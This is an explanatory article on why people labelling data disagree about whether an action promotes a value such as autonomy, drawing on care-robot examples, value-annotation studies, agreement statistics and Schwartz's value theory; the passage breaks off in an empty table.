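# Disagreement about whether an action promotes a value

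## What it means for an action to promote a value

A value is an abstract aim or standard, such as fairness, autonomy or security, that people use to judge actions. An action promotes a value if it serves that value, and demotes the value if it works against it. A value attribution is a judgement that a particular action promotes or demotes a particular value. Researchers collect many of these judgements by asking people, called annotators, to read descriptions of actions or pieces of text and record an attribution, called a label, for each one, often to train an AI system. Annotators who care equally about a value can still give the same item opposite labels.

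Suppose a care robot in an elderly woman's home notices that she has skipped her medicine and tells her family. Ten people are then asked whether telling the family promotes or demotes her autonomy. Six say it demotes her autonomy, because they think autonomy is being left to decide, and she had decided. The other four say it promotes her autonomy, because they think autonomy is being able to go on living one's own life, and she may not be able to do that for much longer if she keeps missing her medicine.

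The ten people are invented, but the robot is close to a real one. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes Dori, a teddy-bear robot for frail older people. If the user keeps refusing a medicine, Dori stops after three prompts and sends a record of the user's intake to family and medical staff. The team first asked 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical workers about some hard cases, including whether giving relatives information about an older person's bowel movements and health infringes that person's privacy. On a scale from 1 (serious infringement) to 7 (no infringement), the care workers averaged 5.82 and the medical staff 4.72. These ratings are evidence about actions, though only imagined ones, and they concern privacy, not autonomy. The scale is also flawed because its upper end combines "no infringement"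 with the claim that knowing the person's health matters more, so a respondent who thinks the report invades the person's privacy but is worth it has no obvious number to pick.

### Importance and rightness are separate questions

Whether an action promotes a value is a separate question from how much that value matters. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a nursing home about a robot that would fetch residents for therapy. Every group put the resident's autonomy above care, so that if she refuses to go, her refusal stands in the end. Every group except the residents also wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. Their shared ranking of autonomy above care does not settle whether urging her reduces her autonomy.

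One caregiver in the same study shows the opposite pattern. When asked about residents who want to walk back to their rooms alone, this caregiver said that both safety and autonomy were at stake, and that safety came first. The caregiver evidently accepts that holding residents back reduces their autonomy, and disagrees with them only about how much autonomy matters compared with safety.

Whether an action is right is a separate question from whether it promotes a value. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) had 524 people, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, read about a human or robot nurse who either accepted or did not accept a patient's refusal to take medicine. Participants found it more morally acceptable to accept the refusal, though they also rated the nurse who did so as less competent and less trustworthy. The experimenters decided beforehand that accepting the refusal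 counted as respect for autonomy, and did not ask participants whether they agreed.

So all ten people could rank autonomy highly and agree that the robot did right, yet still split six to four on whether the call promoted autonomy. One of the six might think that the call reduced the woman's autonomy but that her health justified it.

### Where the judgement comes apart

Annotators can disagree about whether an action promotes a value because they interpret the value word differently, expect the action to have different effects, judge it from different people's viewpoints, or differ on how strong an effect must be to count. They can also disagree because one of them makes a careless mistake.

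The disagreement built into the example is about the meaning of "autonomy", and a written definition does not necessarily end it. The cards that Zhong and Schmiedel gave their interviewees defined autonomy as the ability to make independent decisions and to plan and act so as to achieve one's own goals. Under this definition, a reader who stresses independent decisions will say that the robot demoted autonomy, while one who stresses goals can say that it promoted it. Annotators' answers also depend a good deal on which other values are on the list. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, discussed a similar robot with 123 older people and carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The robot reminds a woman to take her antibiotics, and visiting health professionals can look up whether she has followed medical advice. Their framework treats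 "independence" as a separate value from autonomy. If the ten annotators had been able to choose it, some of the four might have used it to make their point and no longer disputed the six's answer about autonomy. Philosophers who regard autonomy as an essentially contested concept, one whose proper use people dispute on reasonable grounds, would not expect any list to end the disagreement.

Two people can also mean the same thing by a word but expect an action to have different consequences. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of electric cars. Someone who wants to protect nature will favour them if she believes they are cleaner than the alternatives, and dislike them if she believes they do harm. In the robot example, we don't know what the family will do next. They might phone her every morning, or they might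 start looking at nursing homes. An annotator who expects the nursing home and then learns of the phone calls may change the label without changing what she means by autonomy.

How much the consequences matter depends in turn on what "promote" means, and the formal literature has at least two readings of it. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024), an agent realises its values by making the world more compatible with them. Badea (2021), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, wanted a definition that would not commit him to one moral theory, so he counts an action as promoting a value if it is "in the spirit of the value". Increasing the quantity of the value is only one way to do that. Going behind the woman's back may be against the spirit of autonomy even if it keeps her in her own home for years. If annotators are given only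 the word "promotes", each has to choose between these readings, and will probably do so without noticing.

An annotator's label can also depend on whose viewpoint the annotator takes. In Zhong and Schmiedel's interviews, residents connected respect with having their rights recognised, while two relatives thought the robot should show some authority, politely. Kim and colleagues assumed for their design that older adults and their families have the same goals, which removes the difference in viewpoint. Only care workers and medical staff took part in their interviews, so no older person could challenge that assumption. A label can also leave out whose value is at stake. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) gives the example of someone taking a shortcut through a neighbour's garden, which demotes the neighbour's privacy. The label "demotes privacy" would be incomplete because it doesn't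 mention the neighbour.

People who agree about an action's effects may still disagree about how large an effect must be to count as promoting or demoting a value. Two annotators may both think that one call to the family slightly reduces the woman's autonomy, but if the only options are "promotes", "demotes" and "no effect", one may choose "demotes" and the other "no effect". Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a competition for software that finds values in sentences, sets rules for this. A sentence that only partially attains a value counts as attaining it, and if the direction is unclear, both directions receive 0.5.

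Finally, people sometimes make slips, such as reading "tells her family" as "offers to tell her family" or clicking the wrong box late in a long session. A label is a slip if the annotator would take it back on a second look, without new facts or arguments. None of the ten people would do that in the example as described.

The label doesn't show the reasons behind it. Six identical answers of "demotes" could come from a view of what autonomy is, a pessimistic guess about the family, a low threshold for applying the label, or some mixture of these.

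### Why a machine needs the label

Before an AI system can weigh values against each other, a person or procedure must specify which values each available action serves. Formal modellers call the rule that supplies this information the grounding of the values. Badea's MARS (the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System) receives a number for each action *a* and each value *v*: +1 if *a* promotes *v*, −1 if *a* demotes it, and 0 otherwise. In Badea's example, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could take some from Carla's house. Taking it scores +1 for Hal's life, −1 for Carla's life and −1 for property. The ranking of the values is a separate input. To choose between two actions, the system in its simplest version finds the most important value on which their scores differ and picks the action that scores higher on it.

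Applied to the care robot, this scheme has two values, autonomy and health, and two actions, telling the family and keeping quiet. Both groups of annotators agree that telling the family is good for her health. We also assume that, for each value, each group gives keeping quiet the opposite mark to telling.

| Labels taken from | Telling the family (autonomy, health) | Keeping quiet (autonomy, health) | Choice if autonomy ranks first |
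|---|---|---|---|
| the six who answered "demotes" | (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) | keep quiet |
| the four who answered "promotes" | (+1, +1) | (−1, −1) | tell the family |

The robot does opposite things in the two rows, even though the ranking is the same. With the labels from the four, no ranking of the two values would make it keep quiet. A machine with the right priorities can therefore still act on a label that its users would reject.

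Other designs need the same input in other forms. The agent in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) runs its perceptions through a decision tree, which scores every action from −2 to +2 on every duty. In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, the labels sit on the steps from one state of the world to the next, and a sequence of steps can both promote and demote the same value. This suits the care robot fairly well, because a reminder leaves the woman free to choose, while the call to her family, a step later, perhaps does not. Designers often fill in the labels themselves. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) contains a simulated "Medication Dilemma", in which a robot detects that a resident has not taken her medicine. The dilemma sets autonomy against wellbeing, and the designers chose, reasonably, to count a follow-up reminder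 as support for her autonomy.

### Schwartz's values

Most datasets of value labels take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. He proposed ten of them in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same range of values into 19 narrower ones and tested the new list on 6,059 people in ten countries.

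| Basic value | What it aims at | Values in the list of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | thought; action |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | stimulation |
| Hedonism | pleasure | hedonism |
| Achievement | success by social standards | achievement |
| Power | status, control of people and resources | dominance; resources; face |
| Security | safety and stability of self, relationships and society | personal; societal |
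| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking norms | rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | respect for the customs of a culture or religion | tradition |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself | caring; dependability |
| Universalism | tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | concern; nature; tolerance |

Humility is the nineteenth value. The values form a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite, and Schwartz has said from the beginning that the borders between them are arbitrary, like those between colours. So two annotators who choose neighbouring values may hardly disagree. The finer divisions can still matter a good deal. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal security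 did not.

Self-direction of action, defined as the freedom to determine one's own actions, is the closest of the 19 listed values to autonomy. This definition supports the six annotators who think the robot demoted autonomy. But the other four can also cite the theory, because Schwartz and colleagues explain autonomy of action as exercising one's capacity to attain self-chosen goals. The survey items for it include both choosing one's own goals and being self-reliant.

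Schwartz (2022) says that any behaviour typically has implications for more than one value, and that trade-offs among competing values guide what people do. A single action therefore needs a separate label for each value, and people can disagree about any of these labels.

### Texts, actions and persons

Datasets often run together three questions: whether a text expresses a value, whether an action promotes it, and whether a person holds it.

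The question about persons has the most settled method. In the questionnaire that Ponizovskiy and colleagues used, respondents read 57 short portraits, each of a person with certain priorities, and rate how similar they themselves are to that person. A high score for security shows that the respondent cares about security, but not what she thinks is safe.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues studied that gap. They use the term "value-instantiating belief" for the belief that a behaviour serves or thwarts a value, and they measured it separately from the value itself in an online experiment with 1,724 people, most of them in the United States. In one part, participants considered whether to hire an immigrant for an IT job. Some read that he had suffered discrimination, and others that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment. Among those who read about discrimination, people who cared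 more about equality and justice were more favourable to hiring him (a slope of 0.46). Among those who read about the accusation, people who cared more about these values were less favourable (−0.32). So the same value can lead someone to favour an action or oppose it, depending on what she believes the action does. This is evidence about actions, but the experimenters shifted the beliefs by supplying different facts, so it does not show how far people differ when they all have the same facts, as the ten annotators did.

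When labelling a text, an annotator has to infer the motive behind someone else's words. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator found universalism in the argument, and another found achievement and personal security. The paper explains both readings by the effects of having several parties, which may give everyone equal opportunities, or may deal with problems better and so make citizens safer. These explanations concern what a political system promotes, although the original question was about the motive behind a sentence.

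In Touché, annotators mark which of the 19 values a sentence refers to and then, as a separate step, whether what the sentence describes attains or constrains each one. The best software scored 0.39 out of 1 on finding the values and 0.83 on the direction (the measure, F1, penalises both misses and false alarms), although the direction is much easier to guess because there are only two options. Even the second step concerns events as a sentence presents them. For example, "Thank goodness the robot rang my daughter" presents the call as something that made the speaker safer. It doesn't show whether the call promoted the speaker's autonomy, or how much she cares about autonomy.

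Most value labels are nevertheless for texts. Homayounirad and colleagues knew of only one dataset that keeps several annotators' value labels for each item, and its items are arguments, not actions.

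## How much people disagree when they label values

The ten people who judged the care robot's call to the family split six to four. Ten people form 45 pairs, and in 21 of those pairs both people gave the same answer, so their raw agreement (the share of pairs of labels that match) is 47%, about what we would expect if each person had tossed a coin. This was one hard case, and the same ten people might agree about almost everything else, so researchers measure agreement over many items and usually correct it for matches expected by chance.

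### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The correction matters most when a value is rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 texts and mark whether each one expresses humility.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: no | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 texts, so raw agreement is 90%. But each of them said yes to only 10 texts. If each had scattered those 10 yeses at random, both would have said yes to about 1 text (0.1 × 0.1 of the total) and no to about 81 (0.9 × 0.9). They would have agreed on 82 texts without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, compares how far they got above that level with how far they could have got:

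kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair", between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial". These names are only a convention, and a "substantial" kappa may still be too low for a particular use.

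If humility had been common, with 45 joint yeses and 45 joint noes, the same ten splits would have given a chance agreement of 50% and a kappa of 0.80. So kappa can fall as a label gets rarer even though the annotators split just as often. In the original example, only 15 texts received a yes from any annotator, and the annotators agreed on 5 of those. That leaves five agreed examples for teaching a machine to recognize humility, and for that purpose a kappa of 0.44 describes the labels better than 90% agreement does.

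Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the annotators disagree on 10% of the texts. Their 200 labels include 20 yeses, and two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ 18.1% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.100/0.181, or 0.45. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. It can also give some disagreements less weight than others, so a researcher could treat confusing neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle as less serious than confusing opposite ones, whereas basic kappa treats both the same.

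### The ValueEval arguments

Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) collected 9,324 short arguments for a competition in detecting values, and describe them in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*. Three crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) labelled the text of each argument for 54 values, which the team had sorted into 20 broader categories, mostly Schwartz's. One argument against ending economic sanctions is that sanctions provide security and ensure that citizens are treated fairly. Its labels fall under societal security and universalism.

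The arguments come from sources including an Indian debating website, a Chinese question-and-answer site, the *New York Times* and a collection of Islamic religious texts. But according to Homayounirad and colleagues, all the annotators had a Western background, so their labels can't show how much they would disagree with readers from the other cultures that produced some of the arguments.

About half of the arguments come from an earlier dataset of 5,270, for which *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) reports an average alpha of 0.49. Raw agreement would have been much higher but would have meant little. The annotators had to choose one to five values per argument, so two people who each chose three, with none in common, would still have agreed on 48 of the 54. Some values are also very rare. In the full dataset, about 24% of the arguments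 are labelled "be just", 1.3% "be humble" and 0.4% "have loyalty towards friends". Two annotators who assigned "be humble" at random at that rate would agree about that label on 97% of the arguments.

Annotators spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, which is about three seconds per value if they considered all 54. Haste probably caused some of the disagreement.

Homayounirad and colleagues compared agreement across the eight most frequent value categories, using the four annotators (out of 39) whose work overlapped most. They calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. Agreement was substantial for dependability, moderate for personal security, caring and power over resources, and only fair for achievement, societal security and the part of universalism that concerns equality and justice. They suggest that achievement is more subjective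 because it is tied to personal experience, while universalism rests on principles that more people share. Their kappas give this explanation little support, since agreement was only fair for both values. However, universalism was the least frequent of the eight categories, which may have lowered its kappa.

### One value out of ten

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task. Twelve annotators read short Russian texts and chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each. They had a guide with definitions and examples, and they could not choose "none" or name a second value. One text, in which someone says that people have to study and gain knowledge on their own, is labelled self-direction in the dataset. Two annotators labelled each of the 1,000 texts, and the team released both labels, so ValueEval is no longer the only dataset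 that includes more than one person's value labels for each item.

The two annotators chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. They had ten values to choose from, so chance agreement is about 10%, and kappa is 0.58.

This figure probably makes value labelling look easier than it is, because the human annotators saw only texts on which two language models had already agreed. ValueLlama, a model specialised in values, labelled 70,649 candidate texts, and GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model, labelled 43,165 of them again. The team kept the 14,516 texts on which the models agreed and took the 100 highest-scoring ones for each value, with a limit on how many could come from one source. The models agreed on 58% of the candidates for power but only 20% of those for self-direction, so this filter was much harsher for some values than for others.

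Making annotators choose only one value can inflate measured disagreement. A text can express both security and conformity, and two annotators who see both in it may still choose different ones. They count as disagreeing even though each might have accepted the other's answer.

The same 2,000 judgements can also produce very different rates of agreement with the models, depending on how agreement is counted. At least one of the two annotators chose the models' value for 95.0% of the texts, and both chose it for 61.1%. Individual annotators chose it 78.1% of the time. The annotators therefore differed on 376 texts, more than a third of the total, and on 339 of these one of them chose the models' value. The 95.0% figure alone does not show this disagreement.

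### Three values out of 67

Researchers in Helsinki and Ljubljana ran a small trial with a much longer list. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pretnar Žagar describes asking colleagues to label what members of several European parliaments had said about AI in 140 speeches. For each speech, an annotator could choose up to three of 67 values, or write "none" or "more context". The team made its own list because Schwartz's lacks values such as privacy and trustworthiness that often come up in debates about algorithms. Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches, 20 of each, had more than one annotator, so the agreement figures are based on 40 speeches.

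Pretnar Žagar measured agreement with a kappa adapted to multiple labels, Krippendorff's alpha, and the Jaccard index. The Jaccard index divides the number of values that two annotators both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one annotator chooses progress and efficiency and the other chooses efficiency and safety, the index is 1/3. Agreement was poor on every measure except kappa for the Finnish speeches, where it was "fair".

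She names four likely causes. The first is the length of the list, which gave annotators many ways to differ. They could give 50,184 different answers, so she puts the chance that two of them give exactly the same one at about 0.002%. That figure unrealistically assumes they choose at random, and her measures also gave credit for partial overlap. Second, some values were near-synonyms, such as compassion and empathy. Third, annotators differed in how readily they gave any label at all. One abstained on 7 of 20 speeches, and another found values in most of those seven. Fourth, the team had not settled whether to label only the speaker's values or also those of the people the speaker was talking about, or whether a value counts as expressed when someone rejects it.

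The team could remove a good deal of this disagreement by merging the synonyms, shortening the list and writing a rule about whose values count. But people would probably still disagree about one of Pretnar Žagar's examples. In 2017 Olukemi Badenoch told the British Parliament that many of her colleagues enjoy driving and see driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, and asked them to think of people like her, who hate driving and have better things to do with the time. The colleagues might be defending autonomy, safety and independence, and Badenoch might be defending progress, efficiency and convenience. But Pretnar Žagar points out that both sides could claim independence, because keeping the cars off the road makes people independent of AI, while allowing them makes people independent with the help of AI.

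Even if annotators labelled only the speaker's values, they would still have to decide whether driverless cars make people more independent before giving Badenoch's speech the label "independence". That is a question about what an action promotes, even though the item they are labelling is a text.

### Which value, and in which direction

The agreement figures so far are about which value a text expresses. Borenstein and colleagues measured agreement on this and on direction separately, using Reddit posts and comments. The annotators were authors of the paper.

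To measure agreement on presence, the team had three annotators each rank the texts in 50 sets of three by how strongly they expressed a given value, whether for or against it. The instructions give the example "I never went to church", which counts as expressing tradition although it contradicts it. The average correlation between the annotators' rankings was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each set contained one text that the team's software had classed as likely to express the value, one as uncertain and one as unlikely, so the right order may often have been fairly obvious.

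Two annotators marked the direction of 200 texts, 20 for each of Schwartz's ten values, as positive, negative or neither. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.47 overall and varied widely between the values.

| Value | Kappa for direction |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.77 |
| Stimulation | 0.77 |
| Tradition | 0.67 |
| Conformity | 0.61 |
| Benevolence | 0.57 |
| Achievement | 0.51 |
| Security | 0.45 |
| Power | 0.30 |
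| Universalism | 0.26 |
| Self-direction | −0.27 |

With only 20 texts per value, a few different answers would change these numbers a lot. Still, universalism had the second-lowest agreement here, though it was among the values with better agreement in the ranking task. Annotators can apparently see that a post is about equality or tolerance and still disagree about whether it supports or opposes them. Self-direction, the closest of the ten values to autonomy, had low agreement in both tasks.

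The 0.47 is an imperfect measure of disagreement about direction. The "neither" option covers both texts that take no side and texts that don't express the value at all, so some of the disagreement may be about whether the value is present. The instructions also use "negative" both for texts that speak against a value and for texts that describe someone violating it. In a sample of the annotation sheet reproduced in the paper, a commenter mentions a detailed police report of a man beating his girlfriend, and the label is negative towards conformity. The man broke a social norm, but the commenter seems to be condemning him for it. An annotator who judged the commenter's attitude could answer "positive" while agreeing with the other annotators about what happened.

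### Actions

Among these researchers, only Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, had people judge labels for actions. The language model GPT-4 was given 31,000 short descriptions of things people might do. It listed values, rights and duties that bear on each action, and labeled each of them as supporting the action, opposing it or possibly doing either. For driving 50 miles an hour over the speed limit to get one's wife to a hospital, for example, GPT-4 listed safety as opposing the action and well-being as supporting it. People then checked the results.

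Three crowdworkers checked each item in a tenth of the dataset. All three accepted 91% of the values, rights and duties, and all three accepted 87% of the directions. The 87% can't be compared directly with the kappa of 0.47 for Reddit posts, though it looks far better, because these crowdworkers judged a proposed answer with a reason attached. In the hospital example, GPT-4's reason for "opposes" is that speeding endangers everyone on the road. Someone answering without help might think first of the wife's safety and say "supports", but the same person could accept GPT-4's answer as sensible after reading it.

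Sorensen and colleagues ran a second study that asked people for their own views. They recruited 612 people in the United States, making an effort to reach marginalised groups, and showed them 683 values, rights and duties across 100 situations. On average, participants agreed with these 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. In the earlier check, crowdworkers had suggested additions only 0.35% of the time. The researchers were not surprised that agreement was lower than in the earlier check, since an annotator can find a value reasonable for someone to hold without agreeing with it. They also warn that many reports of missing perspectives had little content, such as "Yes" or "do what is correct".

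The 81% is the average rate at which participants said yes to GPT-4's proposals, not the rate at which they agreed with each other. If every participant had accepted 81% of the proposals at random, any two of them would have given the same answer 69% of the time, and kappa would have been zero. The real answers were not random in this way, since some proposals got much more agreement than others, but the average doesn't show how strong that pattern was. A "no" is also ambiguous, because a participant might have thought that the value was irrelevant, that the action affected it in the opposite direction, or that the value didn't matter much. Only the first two are disagreements about whether the action promotes the value. The team found no differences between demographic groups that held up after correcting for the number of tests.

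None of these studies asked several people to decide, without a suggested answer, whether an action promotes or demotes a value, and then corrected their agreement for chance. The care robot's ten annotators made that kind of judgment. The Reddit study comes close in asking about direction, but it used texts rather than actions. *Value Kaleidoscope* did use actions, but its participants were reacting to a machine's answers.

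### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Study | Items | What people did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueEval's predecessor, as reported by Borenstein and colleagues | 5,270 arguments (texts) | chose freely among 54 values | alpha 0.49 |
| Homayounirad and colleagues | ValueEval arguments (texts) | same task, for the eight most frequent categories | Fleiss' kappa from fair to substantial |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | 1,000 Russian texts | chose exactly one of ten values | 62.4%, kappa 0.58 |
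| Pretnar Žagar | 40 speeches (texts) | chose up to three of 67 values | poor; kappa "fair" for Finnish |
| Borenstein and colleagues, presence | 50 sets of three Reddit texts | ranked the texts in each set | rank correlation 0.63 |
| Borenstein and colleagues, direction | 200 Reddit texts | marked positive, negative or neither | kappa 0.47 |
| Sorensen and colleagues, quality check | a tenth of the dataset (actions) | accepted or rejected GPT-4's answers | all three accepted 91% of the values, rights and duties, and 87% of the directions |
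| Sorensen and colleagues, wider survey | 100 situations (actions) | agreed or disagreed with GPT-4's answers | 81% said yes on average |

The percentages in the last column can't be compared with the kappas, or even with one another. The Russian annotators agreed on 62.4% of their texts and the two humility annotators agreed on 90%, yet the Russian annotators have the higher kappa.

Kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement, but not for differences in how hard the tasks are. A longer list of values usually requires finer distinctions. In ValueEval, "be just" and "have equality" are separate values in the list of 54 but belong to the same category in the list of 20. If one annotator chooses the first and another chooses the second, they disagree on the long list but agree on the short one. A researcher can therefore raise the agreement figure for a finished dataset by merging values.

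The choice of items matters just as much. Borenstein and colleagues avoided a random sample of Reddit posts because most would have expressed none of the values. For the direction task, they used texts in which their software had already found a value. Chetvergov and colleagues used texts on which two models agreed, with exactly 100 for each value. In an ordinary stream of posts, nearly all the labels would be "no", and kappa could be much lower for the same annotators, as it was when humility went from common to rare.

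People who approve a suggested label, unlike people who label from scratch, don't have to think of the value themselves, and they can let a doubtful answer pass. High approval therefore shows that people find the suggested answers acceptable, but not that they would have given the same answers on their own.

The studies also used different kinds of annotators. In the Reddit study, three of the paper's authors did the labelling, while Pretnar Žagar used colleagues and ValueEval used crowdworkers who worked quickly. Shared training probably raises agreement, but none of these studies tested this by giving the same items to annotators with and without it.

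Comparisons within one study are safer, because the annotators, the instructions and the way of choosing items stay the same. They also show that average agreement can be a poor guide to agreement on a particular value. In the Reddit study, the overall kappa was 0.47, but the two annotators agreed less often than chance about self-direction, so the overall figure offers little reassurance to a designer who needs labels for autonomy.

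## Which actions people name as serving a value

Annotators start from a text or an action and look for the value. Psychologists have also given people a value and asked what people do to serve it. These answers are closer to the care robot's problem than most of the agreement figures, because they are about actions and nobody has to infer a motive from someone else's words.

### From an abstract value to an example

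*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) starts from Maio's earlier proposal that people represent values at three levels. The first is the whole system of values, which support or oppose one another, as on Schwartz's circle. The second is the single abstract value, such as equality, and the importance a person gives it. The third is the situations, issues and behaviours that the person connects with the value. A value instantiation is a concrete behaviour that someone takes to be an example of a value, much as a fork is an example of cutlery.

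People can agree on the second level and differ on the third. In surveys that Hanel and colleagues cite, a person's country explained only 2–12% of the differences in how important people considered values. Turkish respondents, for example, valued equality as much as other Europeans did, but supported gender equality less. In most European countries, people who cared more about equality in general also cared more about gender equality, while in Turkey the relation was slightly negative. Asking people only about "equality" would not have revealed these differences.

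Some examples of a value are also more typical than others. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) had participants think about either a typical or an atypical case of equality and then divide points between two groups. Those who considered the typical case divided the points more equally. In these experiments, sex discrimination was a typical case and discrimination against left-handed people an atypical one. Ponizovskiy and colleagues point out that participants nevertheless thought both equally unfair. Participants would presumably have given both the same label if asked whether each demotes equality, and that label would not have shown which case they were likely to think of for themselves.

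### Examples that come to mind

In their first study, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to describe typical situations in which a value was important, including who was there and what they did. The study covered 23 of the specific values on Schwartz's longer list, such as honesty, wealth and protecting the environment. Each participant received four values, so only about 30 people in each country described any one value.

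Hanel and colleagues took an example as a sign of shared understanding if at least half of a country's participants gave it. They found seven such examples in Brazil, seven in the UK and none in India. For protecting the environment, 21 of 34 Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in the bin, and for ambition, 28 of 34 British participants mentioned work. Time with friends and time with family passed the threshold for pleasure in both Brazil and the UK. But for 12 of the 23 values, including freedom, loyalty and social justice, no example reached this threshold in any country, even though most participants in each country came from a single university or city. The researchers suggest that people rarely discuss their values and so never settle on common examples.

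The differences between countries were smaller than the team had expected. Only two examples differed by 50 percentage points or more. Putting rubbish in the bin was named by 62% of Brazilian participants but 3% of Indian participants, and making art, as an example of creativity, was named by 57% of British participants but 6% of Indian participants. Some of the smaller differences have an obvious local cause. Indian participants brought up caste when they described equality, and some Brazilian participants connected family security with electric fences.

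Other differences are harder to interpret. Brazilians mentioned saving water as a way to protect the environment more often than the British did, which makes sense because Wales is rainy. Indian participants hardly mentioned it, though water conservation is part of daily life where they live. They may have found it too obvious to write down, or they may save water because they need it rather than to protect the environment. Only the second explanation involves a disagreement about which value the action serves.

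The same uncertainty affects every missing example in this study. British participants did not mention black people or women when they described equality, although earlier research had found that both were standard British examples. The Indian answers are especially weak evidence, because most Indian participants wrote in a second language and the researchers struggled to understand some of their answers.

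### Recognising other people's examples

The second study avoids much of this problem by supplying the examples. Hanel and colleagues gave 427 Brazilian and 250 British students short descriptions of behaviours and asked them to choose the most suitable value from six, with "don't know" as a seventh option. They used 138 behaviours in Brazil and 137 in the UK, mostly taken from the first study. They counted a behaviour as correctly matched if significantly more people chose the value it was meant to illustrate than the next most popular choice.

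By this standard the Brazilians matched 94 behaviours (68%) and the British 110 (80%), with 86 matched by both groups. British students, for instance, recognised saving water as protecting the environment, even though few people in Cardiff had thought of it.

| Source of the behaviour | Matched by Brazilians | Matched by British |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly British answers | 34 of 46 | 45 of 46 |
| Mainly Brazilian answers | 37 of 57 | 37 of 56 |
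| Answers from both countries | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| The researchers | 10 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

The British recognised Brazilian examples about as well as the Brazilians did. The Brazilians did worse than the British on British examples. Hanel and colleagues report that this gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but their test compared only the number of successes, 34 for the Brazilians and 45 for the British. The Brazilians also had 12 failures and the British had 1, and a test that includes these makes chance an unlikely explanation.

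People think of different examples of a value, but they mostly recognise one another's examples. Someone who doesn't mention an action when asked about autonomy may still agree that it serves autonomy.

The matching task was fairly easy, though. The researchers picked the five alternative values at random, so the intended one must often have been the only sensible choice. They also judged matches by the group's answers, which can hide much individual disagreement. If 24 of 40 people chose the intended value and 10 chose another, the behaviour would count as correctly matched, although 16 people had not chosen the intended value. The task also could not reveal disagreement about whether a behaviour promotes a value or works against it. Participants completed sentences such as "Leisure time is promoted most by valuing …" with the value that would lead someone to do the thing. They could not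 answer that the behaviour works against a value, as six of the care robot's ten annotators did.

For five behaviours, the two countries gave very different answers even so.

| Behaviour | Brazilian participants | British participants |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | pleasure 84%, freedom 13% | pleasure 25%, freedom 75% |
| Maintaining a good work–life balance | success 73%, a varied life 6% | success 12%, a varied life 79% |
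| Being able to buy organic food | wealth 6% | wealth 61% |
| Living your own life and not following the crowd | self-discipline 84%, freedom 1% | self-discipline 13%, freedom 83% |
| Customer service | social justice 61%, helpfulness 21% | social justice 7%, helpfulness 83% |

The fourth behaviour matters most for autonomy. Schwartz places freedom under self-direction and self-discipline under conformity, which are on opposite sides of his circle of values. A Brazilian and a British annotator could both admire a woman who goes her own way and still label her actions with opposing values. Translation may explain part of the difference, and a different set of options might have produced different answers.

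### Beliefs that reverse a value's effect

The matching task shows which value people connect with a behaviour. In an experiment on value-instantiating beliefs, Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested what happens when people think the behaviour serves or harms the value.

Participants read three vignettes (short invented situations), including the one about hiring an immigrant. For each one, the researchers randomly gave each participant a version that presented the behaviour as serving a value, one that presented it as harming that value, or a neutral one. In the second, participants considered sharing a ride with a stranger. Earlier passengers described the driver either as extremely careful or as a young man who kept stopping for energy drinks and seemed to have come from a party. The third was about a training course whose instructor either wanted complete trust and memorised answers or asked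 challenging questions and discussed controversial topics.

The table gives the slope for each version, which is the change in attitude towards the behaviour (on a seven-point scale) for each extra point of importance a participant gave the value.

| Behaviour and value | Described as serving the value | Neutral | Described as harming the value |
|---|---|---|---|
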